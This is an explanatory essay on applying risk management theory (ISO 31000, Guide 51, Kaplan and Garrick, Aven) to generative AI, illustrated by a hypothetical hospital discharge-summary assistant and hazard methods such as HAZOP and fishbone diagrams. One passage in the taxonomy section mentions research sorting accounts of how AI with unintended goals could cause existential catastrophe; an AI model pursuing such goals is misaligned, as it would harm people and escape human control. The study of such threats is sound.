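# Risk management theory as a foundation for proactive risk assessment of generative AI

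## What risk management is and what makes an assessment proactive

Risk management is how an organisation finds out what could go wrong with something it makes or does, judges how much each possibility matters, and decides what to do about it. The first two steps are called risk assessment. An assessment is proactive when people carry it out before the harm it concerns has happened. Nuclear power, aviation, medicine and finance have practised risk management for decades, and their definitions and techniques overlap enough to form a common body of theory. Researchers, standards bodies and AI companies are now trying to apply this theory to generative AI, which includes models that produce text, images, code or other content and the agents that run on them.

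These techniques were first developed for weapons. According to BINUS University's *History of Risk Assessment* (2020), the US military published a guideline in 1949 on failure modes and effects analysis, a method of examining a system part by part to work out how each could fail and what would follow. In 1962, during a study of the Minuteman missile's launch controls, Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault tree analysis, a method of working backwards from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. By 1971, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), NASA and the aircraft makers had fault-tree tools that would also work on reactors. The engineer Norman Rasmussen used them to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. Critics attacked the 1975 result so harshly that the Commission disavowed the study's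 executive summary, but the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 restored its standing.

### The vocabulary, in one hospital

A hypothetical hospital buys an assistant for writing discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened on the ward and which medicines to continue. The assistant uses a general-purpose language model to draft each summary from the patient's record, and a clinician corrects and signs it. Suppose the ward stopped a patient's blood thinner on the third day because of bleeding, but the draft lists the drug among those to continue.

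The standard terms for this come from *Risk Management* (2022), the vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A hazard is a source of potential harm, here the model's tendency to produce fluent statements that the record does not support. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, even if it is not harmful in itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of how the theory fits the most capable general-purpose models, gives ambiguous decision authority as an example. At the hospital, that might be a rota that leaves unclear whether the junior doctor or the consultant checks the medicines list.

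The event is the clinician signing the wrong list. ISO also counts it as an event when something expected doesn't happen, such as a missing follow-up appointment. The consequence is that the family doctor renews the prescription and the patient bleeds again. A control is any measure that maintains or changes the risk, such as the clinician's reading of the draft. ISO adds that controls do not always have the intended effect. For example, a clinician who has signed twenty letters by the end of a shift may miss an error in the draft.

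Suppose the hospital issues 10,000 summaries a year and one draft in a hundred contains a serious medicines error. The inherent risk, before anyone checks the drafts, is 100 dangerous letters a year. If clinicians catch 90, the residual risk is the other ten, plus any risks that nobody has identified. If the wards get busier and clinicians catch only 70, the known residual risk triples to 30, even though the model hasn't changed.

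### The stages of ISO 31000

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, sets out the procedure that applies these terms. It is guidance for any organisation and any kind of risk, and ISO offers no certification against it. ISO is preparing a third edition and has closed the comment period on a committee draft.

The process starts with scope, context and criteria. The organisation considers the decisions it has to make, its objectives and obligations, the views of those affected, and its available time and staff. It then decides what the assessment will cover and sets risk criteria, which it will later use to judge whether a risk matters. The hospital might include adult wards, exclude paediatrics, and decide whether to cover the vendor's model. It might then set a limit of five signed summaries a year containing a serious medicines error. ISO calls for criteria to be set at the start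 but allows them to be amended later. If the hospital measured ten errors before choosing its limit, it would probably choose one that allowed ten.

Organisations identify risks within that boundary by drawing on historical data, theoretical analysis, expert opinion and the needs of the people involved. They describe each risk's sources, events, causes and possible consequences, and commonly keep the resulting list in a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to also show the assumptions and methods behind the entries, so that an auditor can trace them. The register should include risks even when their sources are outside the organisation's control. For example, the hospital cannot retrain the vendor's model, but it should still list the risk of the wrong drug appearing in a letter.

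Most of the labour goes into analysis, which means working out how each listed risk would come about, how likely it is, how bad it would be and how well existing controls limit it. The result is a level of risk and a statement of how much confidence it deserves. For the hospital, this means pulling several hundred drafts, comparing them with the records, and then separately finding out how many of the errors clinicians catch. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify and recommends combining techniques where the consequences are severe.

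Evaluation compares the result with the criteria; here, ten errors exceed the limit of five. Possible decisions include doing nothing further, doing more analysis, adding new treatment, or reconsidering the objectives. Reconsidering the objectives is a realistic option, since the hospital may not need a machine-written medicines list at all.

In treatment, the hospital makes a plan for the risks that failed evaluation, setting out who is responsible, the dates and what risk will remain. The hospital could avoid the risk by dropping the tool. It could also remove the source by copying the medicines list straight from the pharmacy system, lower the likelihood with an automatic cross-check, or buy insurance. Treatment can introduce new risks, so the hospital analyses the changed system again. For example, if a cross-check raises an alert on every second draft, clinicians will learn to click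 past alerts. ISO describes the whole process as iterative, although the diagrams look sequential, and monitoring and review continue throughout. After launch, the hospital keeps counting errors and reopens the assessment if the count changes.

### Whose loss counts

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be welcome or unwelcome. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for people who draft safety standards, instead defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Harm here means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Other definitions of risk are also in use.

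The hospital example shows how ISO 31000 and Guide 51 differ. A patient bleeds at home, recovers, and never connects the bleeding with the letter. The hospital loses no money or reputation and meets its target for prompt discharges. If those are its only objectives, an ISO 31000 assessment can leave the case out entirely, whereas it counts in full under Guide 51. The gap narrows if the hospital chooses to include patient safety in its objectives. ISO 31000 also lists sharing a risk through contracts or insurance as a treatment, but an insurance policy compensates the hospital without changing the patient's chance of bleeding. Ziosi and colleagues do not count risk transfer as mitigation because it does not reduce harm. They take their stages from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content, which seems right for systems whose failures mostly harm people outside the organisation.

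Guide 51 also breaks down the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. Ten wrong letters may therefore injure fewer than ten patients, because a community pharmacist may notice the blood thinner in time. To reduce risk, the Guide ranks design changes that remove the hazard first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions. By that ranking, the hospital's strongest option is to copy the medicines list from the pharmacy system, and its weakest is a banner asking clinicians to check AI-generated text. The Guide also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as signing a letter without reading it, which the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour.

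Neither document explains how to carry out an analysis. The only entry in ISO 31000's bibliography points to IEC's *Risk management* (2019), number 31010, a catalogue of assessment techniques. According to IEC (2019), it summarizes each technique, compares their applications, benefits and limitations, and gives references to fuller accounts. Analysts use it to choose a technique, since a team with plenty of failure data and a fixed design will want a different method from a team with neither. The catalogue does not establish whose harm matters, and a note in the previous edition, IEC/ISO's *Risk management* (2009), said that it did not deal specifically with safety and referred readers to Guide 51.

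### Before the harm and after it

*Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024), an interview study of nine practitioners in British finance, makes the usual distinction between proactive risk management, which aims to recognise and address risks in advance, and reactive risk management, which deals with them as they materialise. The literature McGee reviews treats the two as complements whose balance depends on the situation, and gives reactive practice more weight as uncertainty grows.

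A proactive assessment covers only the failures that somebody imagined. Perhaps nobody at the hospital thought the assistant might mix up two patients with the same surname until a nurse caught it happening. After that near miss, the hospital can add the error to the register and has its first real evidence of how often it occurs. If the hospital relied only on such discoveries, it would learn about some failures only after they had harmed patients, and the knowledge would come too late to help those whose harm was irreversible. Reactive work also needs preparation, because the hospital cannot count what clinicians changed unless it decides before launch to keep both the drafts and the corrected versions.

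How early an assessment comes is also a matter of degree. A test just before release comes before the harm, but by then the developer has spent the money and announced the date. An assessment before the final training run can still change what the developer builds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that AI developers do most of the risk management work before that run. They would model how harm could occur, set the level of risk not to exceed, and predict which safeguards they will need. Only measurements on the model itself, and open-ended attempts to provoke unforeseen behaviour, would have to wait until the model exists.

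### Where generative AI strains the process

The first difficulty is defining the scope. The hospital can say what its assistant is for, but the company that trained the underlying model may also sell it to banks, schools and programmers, and cannot list all the uses they will make of it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that customers also adapt such models to new purposes, which blurs the distinction between users and producers and leaves blind spots where one firm's component meets another's. Existing AI-specific standards are of limited help because they mostly address narrow systems.

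The limited record of failures makes risks harder to identify and analyze. Many public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that drew attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Many controls are also recent, and some have no long track record in real use. Rasmussen faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when he had to estimate the probability of major reactor accidents. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that he proposed to calculate the probabilities of a vast number of chains of component failures and add them up, using a growing body of operating data.

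A language model's behaviour comes from training on enormous quantities of text, and nobody specified it line by line. An analyst therefore has no list of parts with known failure rates and no detailed design against which to spot a deviation. The model can also produce a correct draft from a patient record one day and a wrong one from the same record the next. Ziosi and colleagues make the general point that techniques from bounded, deterministic systems are harder to apply here. But people can measure parts of the hospital around the model, such as the share of errors that clinicians catch. This is one reason why an assessment of a particular use can have better evidence behind it than an assessment of the model alone.

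When the vendor replaces the model, the several hundred drafts the hospital has checked are evidence only about the old one, so the hospital has to check new drafts. ISO's advice to iterate still holds, but the vendor's updates now determine how often the hospital must do so.

### Why a capability test does not measure risk

AI developers mostly analyse their systems by testing what the models can do. Ziosi and colleagues object that such tests cannot by themselves express risk, and the hospital's arithmetic shows why. Let *N* be the number of summaries a year, *e* the share of drafts with a serious error and *c* the share of those errors that clinicians catch. The number of wrong letters that go out is then

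*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

A test of the model estimates the error rate *e* at best, and only for the records in the test. If two hospitals use the same model on the same 10,000 patients, with the same error rate of one in a hundred, the hospital whose clinicians catch 90% of the errors will send out ten wrong letters, and the one whose clinicians catch 50% will send out fifty. The risk also depends on how severe each error is. A test may also show that a model has a more alarming ability, such as finding flaws in software, but the risk still depends on who gets access, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. A low score does not prove that an ability is absent, because testers may have given the model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have.

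Test scores are still useful. Campos and colleagues treat them as key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for a risk, and pair them with key control indicators, which are measurable proxies for the effectiveness of safeguards. A model of how harm occurs links both indicators to the maximum acceptable level of risk, so any two of the three determine the third. With the hospital's limit of five wrong letters and an error rate of one in a hundred, clinicians must catch 95% of the errors. If the error rate doubles, they must catch 97.5%.

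The calculation is reliable only if the catch rate stays the same when the error rate changes. Suppose an update halves the errors to one draft in two hundred. By the formula, a catch rate of 90% now keeps the hospital within its limit. But clinicians who have seen weeks of clean drafts read less closely, and if they catch only 60% of the remaining 50 errors, 20 wrong letters go out, twice as many as before the update.

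## How risk is defined and what each definition measures

Soon after its founding, the Society for Risk Analysis appointed a committee to define the word "risk". The risk researcher Stan Kaplan recalled in a 1996 speech, quoted in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, that the committee worked for four years, gave up, and advised authors to choose their own definitions and explain them clearly. Aven (2023) writes in *On the gap between theory and practice in defining and understanding risk* that the discussion is still going on. An assessor who adopts one definition will record things that an assessor using another would leave out.

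### Probability times severity

The simplest definition of risk is the probability of a harmful event times its severity. If the probability is per year and the damage is in money, risk is measured in euros or dollars per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. Analysts call this the expected loss, which equals the average loss over a very long run of similar years. Guide 51 defines risk more loosely as the "combination" of probability and severity, which does not require multiplying them.

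Expected loss reduces a risk to a single number, which is convenient but doesn't distinguish frequent, smaller losses from rare, much larger ones. If a warehouse has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a flood costing $1 million, its expected loss is $100,000 a year, and the owner can compare that with the price of a flood wall. A dam with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a failure costing $10 billion has the same expected loss. The warehouse owner can save up for a flood, but a dam failure would probably bankrupt the dam's owner, and much of the loss would fall on the people downstream.

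Pooling many such risks makes annual losses far more predictable for the warehouses than for the dams. An insurer covering 10,000 separate warehouses should expect about 1,000 floods a year, and in almost every year it will pay out between $900 million and $1.1 billion. An insurer covering 10,000 dams has the same expected loss of $1 billion, but it will pay nothing in about nine years out of ten and at least $10 billion in the other. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) accepts in its glossary that expected values can be informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, but not otherwise. Both insurers cover 10,000 sites, so "large" presumably has to mean large relative to how rare the event is. Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, calls expected loss the best example of a general concept of risk that misguides decision-makers.

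The insurers' calculation also treats floods as independent of one another, which is a poor assumption for generative AI. If a thousand hospitals use the same language model and the vendor releases a faulty update, all the hospitals may start sending wrong letters in the same week.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

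*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *n*.

They call "probability times consequence" misleading and prefer "probability and consequence". With invented figures, and treating the scenarios as mutually exclusive, the hospital's set for one year might look like this:

| Scenario | Probability | Patients seriously harmed | Probability of at least this much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated wrong drug lines get past clinicians | 0.5 | 1 | 0.551 |
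| A model update drops one class of drug from every list for a week | 0.05 | 20 | 0.051 |
| A software fault swaps patients' records across the hospital | 0.001 | 500 | 0.001 |

The analyst fills in the last column by sorting the scenarios from least to most severe and adding up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotting that column against the number of patients gives a risk curve, or exceedance curve. The expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.001 × 500, or two patients a year. An assistant that harmed exactly two patients every year would have the same expected loss but no chance of harming 500.

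The curve distinguishes the warehouse from the dam in the same way. The chance of losing at least $1 million is 1 in 10 for the warehouse and 1 in 100,000 for the dam. The chance of losing at least $10 million is zero for the warehouse and still 1 in 100,000 for the dam. The two curves cross, and Kaplan and Garrick say that in such cases neither risk is simply bigger. Ranking them requires deciding how much worse a catastrophe is than a string of smaller losses, and ranking by expected loss makes that judgment implicitly.

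Damage can also have several dimensions. In a study of trains carrying spent nuclear fuel, Kaplan and Garrick tabulated the probability that at least a given number of people would receive at least a given dose of radiation. The hospital could likewise count injured patients and leaked records separately, so it would not have to decide how many leaked records are as bad as one injured patient.

A list of scenarios is never complete, and critics of Rasmussen's reactor study objected that the danger lay in whatever he had failed to list. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a category called "other" and asking what probability it deserves. An analyst always has some evidence, which is that nothing in this category has happened yet. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, converts that record into a number. Suppose an analyst at the hospital begins by treating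 every failure rate as equally plausible, and 10,000 letters then go out with no unlisted failure. By the theorem, the chance of one in the next letter is about 1 in 10,000, so the analyst should still expect roughly one in the coming year. This estimate is much better than none, but the triplet also needs a consequence, and a clean record provides no information about how bad an unimagined failure would be.

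### Chance and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know, by calculation or from past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to any such group. The hospital's wrong drug lines are, or can become, risks in Knight's sense because the hospital issues 10,000 similar letters a year and can count the errors. It is uncertain, in his sense, whether a new model will help somebody build a weapon nobody has built before, because there are no earlier instances to count.

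Knight wrote that this distinction makes no practical difference for a single decision, because people put their opinion into the form of a probability and treat it like any other. Kaplan and Garrick go further, arguing that a lack of data is exactly when an analyst needs probability. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which they define by comparison with a lottery. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

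Aven (2016) agrees that an analyst can always state such a number, but worries that it may seem to rest on more knowledge than the analyst has. Suppose an analyst knows only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and that its most likely value is ½. Many probability distributions fit that description, and choosing one adds information the analyst does not have. The analyst can instead report a range of distributions or use a decision method that does not require probabilities.

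Risk analysts now usually distinguish random variation (aleatory uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The hospital faces both. If it knew that the rate of serious errors was exactly 1%, the yearly total would still vary by chance, mostly between 80 and 120 in 10,000 drafts. But it has checked perhaps 300 drafts and found three errors, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 20 to 290 bad drafts a year. Checking 3,000 drafts and finding 30 errors would narrow that range to roughly 70 to 140, but no amount of checking would reduce the random variation around the true rate.

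Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition of risk accounts for uncertainty about how often a scenario occurs. It gives each scenario a probability curve over its possible frequencies instead of a single probability, so the single risk curve becomes a family of curves. An analyst can then report, for example, 90% confidence that harm to 20 or more patients occurs no more often than once in ten years. Kaplan and Garrick had Rasmussen's study in mind, which an official review had criticised mainly for the uncertainty in its risk curves.

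Most of the uncertainty about generative AI comes from lack of knowledge. Some comes from random variation, since a model can give different answers to the same request, but a tester can measure that by repeating the request. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attribute the lack of knowledge to the technology's short history, large gaps in existing analysis, and developers' unwillingness or inability to give outsiders full access to their models. They add that the training process gives even the developer no blueprint for predicting what the model will do. Observing a model in a laboratory is not enough to establish how it will behave elsewhere or alongside other models.

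Even for the hospital's narrow use, the range of 20 to 290 depends on next year's patients resembling the sample and on the vendor not changing the model. The width of the interval does not account for the chance that either assumption is wrong.

### Strength of knowledge as part of the risk

Aven and Renn (2009) define risk as uncertainty about and severity of the consequences of an activity for something that people value. Aven (2010), in *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management*, writes this as (*A*, *C*, *U*), where *A* is events, *C* is their consequences, and *U* is uncertainty about both. The definition doesn't include probability, which an assessor adds when describing the risk as (*A*, *C*, *U*, *P*, *K*), where *P* is the assessor's probabilities and *K* is the background knowledge and assumptions behind them.

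Aven (2010) illustrates the difference with an analyst in the 1970s who has to estimate the chance that an offshore diver will develop health problems over the next 30 years. There are no strong signs of danger, so the analyst says 1%. Many divers later developed severe health problems. The 1% may have been a fair summary of the evidence at the time, but readers could not tell from it that hardly anyone understood what deep diving does to the body.

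The same paper includes a case study of a liquefied gas plant near Stavanger. The first risk assessment was done before the engineering studies began. When the contractor repeated it with the engineering details, the estimated frequency of accidents killing at least 100 people rose by a factor of 56. One assumption in the analysis was that the gas would ignite immediately if a passing ship struck a tanker at the quay. In Aven's simplified model of a leak, immediate ignition exposes nobody outside the plant, whereas delayed ignition causes a fire that kills five people or an explosion that kills ten. An assessor who assumes immediate ignition therefore excludes the fatal outcomes before assigning any probabilities.

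To make such weaknesses visible, Aven (2016) proposes that assessors report each probability with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. They would base this judgement on how well justified the assumptions are, how much reliable and relevant data there is, whether experts agree, and how well they understand the phenomena involved. The hospital's error rate would score reasonably well on data as long as the model stays the same. Its 0.001 probability for swapped records would score badly on all four criteria because it is more or less a guess.

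A wide enough family of curves can express ignorance, as Kaplan and Garrick could reply, but only about quantities the analyst knows to be uncertain, such as the error rate. Every curve in the family would have taken immediate ignition for granted, so even a wide family would not have expressed doubt about that assumption. Aven's approach has its own drawbacks. Strength of knowledge is a verbal judgement that two assessors may grade differently, and the definition does not specify how much extra caution weak knowledge calls for. For generative AI these drawbacks seem acceptable, because a probability alone does not show whether it was measured on last spring's model or today's.

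The Society for Risk Analysis, whose glossary committee Aven led, avoided the old committee's failure by separating definitions of risk from measurements of it. In its glossary, the Society accepts seven verbal definitions and lists expected loss, the triplets and Aven's description as possible metrics, but warns that none of these metrics is the risk itself.

### Whether good outcomes count

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Unlike the other definitions, this one requires an assessor to name an objective before there can be any risk to it, and it allows the effect to be positive. The Society for Risk Analysis reads it as one case of a more general idea, that risk is the consequences of an activity and the uncertainty about them. In ISO's case, the objectives are the reference point for the consequences.

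Touzet and colleagues note that many experts disagree with including good outcomes in the definition of risk. Knight observed that in everyday speech people talk of the risk of a loss and the uncertainty of a gain. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of an heir who does not yet know whether the estate is worth $1 million or $2 million. The heir is uncertain, but nobody would say that the heir faces a risk. Aven (2010), however, lets severity cover gains as well as losses. Under the Society's glossary, consequences can be good or bad, but at least one possible outcome must be undesirable.

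There is a reasonable case for the broad view. If the assistant saves ten minutes on each summary, it frees about 1,700 hours of doctors' time a year, and a hospital that looked only at harm might reject a tool that would improve its patients' care. Kaplan and Garrick also consider benefits, but they count them in the decision rather than in the risk. They insist that nobody can judge a risk acceptable without looking at the costs and benefits that come with it.

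Counting harms separately from benefits is better for generative AI, because the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed. If a hospital combines the hours an AI assistant saves doctors and the injuries it causes patients into one total, the time saved can offset the injuries without a reader of the total noticing. However, a count of harm should include any harm the assistant prevents. If doctors would have sent fifteen wrong letters without the assistant and send ten with it, patients are safer. This comparison, known as marginal risk, is relevant to deciding how much risk to accept.

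The definitions lead to quite different entries in the hospital's risk register:

| Definition | What the assessor records | What the assessor can omit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability times severity | Two patients seriously harmed per year | That the two is an average which includes a small chance of 500 |
| Kaplan and Garrick's triplets | Three scenarios, each with a probability and a number of patients, plus an "other" category | Assumptions shared by all the scenarios, such as an unchanged model |
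| ISO 31000 | Readmissions may exceed the target; discharges may be faster than planned | Injuries that affect none of the hospital's objectives |
| Aven | The scenarios and probabilities, with a note that the error rate comes from 300 drafts by the previous model | A single figure to compare with a limit |

### An assessment scheme built from a definition

In *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*, Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025) try to build an assessment scheme for generative AI from a definition of risk. Most of them hold posts in the AI standards groups of IEEE, the engineers' professional association. They wrote the paper to inform P3396, a recommended practice on AI risk, but the paper carries a disclaimer that it is not an IEEE standard.

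"Risk management theory as a foundation for proactive risk assessment of generative AI" starts with risk as probability times severity and considers which adverse events an AI system can cause. The paper defines process risk as risk from how people build or operate the system, for example with biased training data or too little testing. Outcome risk comes from what the system produces and its consequences. The paper gives priority to outcomes, on the grounds that a perfectly transparent model can still produce harmful content and a carelessly built one may do little damage if its outputs are benign.

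The paper sorts generative AI outputs into four categories. Perception-level output affects what people believe they have seen or heard, as a deepfake video does, and its main danger is deception. Knowledge-level output conveys facts and may misinform. Decision or action-plan output recommends or makes a choice, such as which medicine to take, and a bad choice can injure someone or deny them a loan. Control tokens, such as passwords and commands, operate a system directly and can lead to security breaches. For each category, the paper lists likely harms, the process failures that contribute to them, and the duties of developers, deployers and users. For the last two categories, it also lists the duties of regulators.

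A discharge summary falls into several of these categories at once, which Tong and colleagues allow for. The statement that the ward stopped the blood thinner on the third day is knowledge. The list of medicines to continue is an action plan. If the pharmacy's computer fills prescriptions from that list before anyone has read it, the list is also a control token. The perception category technically applies too, because it includes descriptive text that portrays events, but remedies such as watermarks and consent from the people depicted will not catch a wrong drug.

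Splitting up the letter this way helps assign responsibility for each part. Under the scheme, the developer should reduce fabrication in factual statements, and the reader should verify anything critical. For recommendations, the main responsibility often falls on the deployer, which has to test the system in its own setting and keep a human in charge. The hospital would therefore test the medicines list separately from the narrative and could not leave the list's accuracy to the vendor.

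The scheme is weaker as a measure of risk. It puts a wrong vitamin and a wrong blood thinner in the same category, although severity is half of the definition the paper starts from. A follow-up appointment missing from the letter is hard to classify, because the assessor classifies only what the model produced. The four categories come from an account of how people think, in which perception leads to knowledge and knowledge to decisions. They do not really follow from probability times severity, and an assessor could combine them just as well with Aven's definition or with the triplets. The categories are a good checklist for finding harms, but the hospital still has to work out how many patients those harms will affect.

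## Finding hazards before they cause harm

An assessor can estimate the probability of a hazard only after somebody has thought of it. To find hazards, a team can work forwards from the system, asking how each part could behave differently from what its designers intended and following the effects until they reach a person or stop. It can also work backwards from an injury, asking what could have led to it.

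Each direction misses some hazards. If the hospital's team works backwards from a patient's bleeding, it can find the error in the drug line, the rushed signature and the unclear rota. It won't discover that the assistant copies an old psychiatric history into a letter the patient's relatives will read, because that causes no bleeding. A team working forwards through the contents of the draft could find the disclosure, but it would also spend time on harmless deviations, such as a misspelt ward name, and might never reach the rota.

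The team records what it finds in the risk register. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to show the assumptions and methods behind the entries, and how the entries have changed over time. One entry at the hospital might state that a letter could list another patient's medicines, that the likely cause is two patients with the same surname, and that the only control is the clinician reading the letter. It might also record that a workshop found this hazard in March, when the vendor's previous model was in use. When the model changes, a reader can see which entries to reopen. The team should also keep a record of the hazards it rejected and why, because those reasons may stop being valid. For example, if the team rejected a hazard because the assistant could not open other patients' records, it would need to reconsider that decision if the vendor added a search function.

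### HAZOP guidewords

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a forward search that engineers developed for chemical plants. *Dynamic risk assessment of hospital oxygen supply system* demonstrates it on a hospital's oxygen pipes. Experts divide a diagram of the system into sections called nodes. At each node, they combine a standard guideword with a physical quantity to get a deviation. For example, "over" plus "temperature" gives overheating. They then look for each deviation's causes, note existing safeguards, and propose more where the risk is too high.

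A list in *Risk Analysis of a Fuel Storage Terminal Using HAZOP and FTA* has seven guidewords: no, less, more, other, inverse, part of, and in addition. Analysts often add "early" and "late". The discharge-summary assistant has four natural nodes: the software collects the patient's record, the model writes a draft, a clinician corrects and signs it, and the hospital sends it. Applied to the medicines list, the guidewords yield hazards like these:

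| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The letter has no medicines list | The record system timed out and the model wrote around the gap | The family doctor assumes that nothing has changed |
| Part of | The list leaves out a drug started on the ward | The record was too long and the software cut it off | The patient stops a treatment too early |
| More | A dose is ten times too high | The model dropped a decimal point | Overdose |
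| In addition | The list includes a drug that the ward stopped | The record holds both the admission list and the current one | The patient bleeds again |
| Inverse | "Start" appears where the record has "stop" | The model misread an abbreviation | The patient takes a drug that the ward ruled out |
| Other than | The list belongs to another patient | Two patients share a surname | Two patients get the wrong treatment, and one loses privacy |
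| Early | The model writes the draft before the pharmacist's last change | Staff request drafts on the morning of discharge | The family doctor continues the old dose |
| Late | The letter arrives after the patient has seen the family doctor | Drafts wait in a queue for a signature | The doctor prescribes from last year's list |

The same guidewords also apply to less obvious properties. "More" applied to certainty describes a draft that reports suspected pneumonia as confirmed, an error that language models make easily and that a clinician could miss. "No" applied to the clinician's check means that the clinician signs the letter without reading it. "Late" applied to the vendor's notices means that the vendor announces a model change days after making it. With four nodes, six properties at each and eight guidewords, the team has 192 combinations to discuss, which is why these workshops take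 days.

According to the oxygen study, HAZOP is based on the principle that a system is safe when all its quantities are within their designed ranges. This is hard to apply to a general chatbot, because a good answer has no design value in the way that an oxygen pipe has a design pressure. The discharge assistant is an easier case because its letters can be checked against the patient's record. But a letter that matches the record perfectly can still lead to harm if the family doctor reads only the first page.

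HAZOP is also poorly suited to tracing effects that pass from one part of a system to another. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, a case study of a driverless bus, criticises traditional HAZOP for having no clear way to follow a fault into downstream modules, so analysts can overstate or understate its effects. At the hospital, a team that examines only the draft will overstate the effects of a wrong drug line if clinicians nearly always catch it, and understate them if the pharmacy's computer fills prescriptions before anyone has read the letter.

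Strict deviation analysis needs trained practitioners and a well-defined model of the system, and hospitals often don't document their services that way. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* therefore treats guidewords as prompts for discussion and encourages teams to change them. This seems the sensible way to use them on a language model too.

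### What-if questions

The structured what-if technique, SWIFT, is a looser forward search. A facilitator takes a whole process and asks questions beginning "what if", using a few guidewords, such as timing and amount, to keep the group focused. What if the vendor updates the model on a Friday night? What if the ward discharges thirty patients before a holiday? These questions bring in events around the letter that a line-by-line study of its contents might miss. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries, notes that SWIFT takes relatively little time.

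A systematic review of surgical safety, *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk-assessment methods for patient safety*, includes one study in which groups using SWIFT identified 102 risks outside the operation itself. The study's top 20 recommendations were thought to address about 75% of the total estimated risk. This estimate is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't account for processes or risks the groups overlooked.

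### Fishbone diagrams

A fishbone diagram works backwards from a harm to its causes. The team writes the harm at the head of the fish and draws a bone for each category of cause, commonly chosen from machinery, people, surroundings, methods, management and money. The team then keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example that Koessler and Schuett cite, the harm is a failed aircraft tyre. One cause under machinery is mismatched tyres, and one cause of the mismatch is that somebody replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

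In the hospital's fishbone diagram, the head might be a patient who bleeds after resuming a blood thinner that the ward had stopped. Under "people", the clinician signed the letter without reading it because it was the twentieth of the shift, and letters pile up until the ward round ends. Under "machinery", the draft included the stopped drug because the patient's record has two unlabelled medicines lists. The hospital can label the lists without changing the model, and testing the model alone might never have revealed the problem.

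In a fishbone diagram, causes run one way, towards the head. Koessler and Schuett warn that the diagram therefore misses feedback loops and does not suit problems such as competition between developers. The hospital has such a loop, because clinicians read drafts less closely as the drafts improve. A fishbone has no natural place for an improvement that causes harm. System-theoretic analysis, which treats people and software as one system, handles feedback loops better.

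### Taxonomies as prompts

A risk taxonomy is a ready-made set of categories, and a team can ask how each one might occur in its own system. One category in MIT's repository is unequal performance across groups. The hospital's team could use it to ask whether drafts are worse for patients whose notes came through an interpreter, a question that people in a workshop on drug lists could easily miss.

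Teams can also find gaps by crossing two sets of categories in a grid. Koessler and Schuett describe a grid that Google DeepMind researchers used to sort published accounts of how AI with unintended goals could cause an existential catastrophe. The researchers classified each account by the technical source of the goals and the path to catastrophe, and found no published account for some combinations. Those combinations may be impossible or merely neglected, so a team looking for hazards can examine them next.

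The AI Risk Repository is the largest of the well-known collections. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) describes the March 2026 version, which contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The team retrieved 17,288 records, screened 7,945 of them, stopping when software predicted that further screening was unlikely to find more relevant ones, and read 91 in full. This search produced 43 documents, and the team has since added 31 that experts recommended. Each entry is classified by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and by type of harm, in seven domains with 24 subdomains. Many entries describe the same risk because the documents overlap, so the repository contains fewer than 1,725 distinct hazards.

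The repository does not rate the likelihood or severity of risks or record interactions between them. Its compilers excluded documents not in English and taxonomies for a single sector, and they suggest that users in a narrow field such as medical diagnostics may do better with a specialised list. They have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks consistently.

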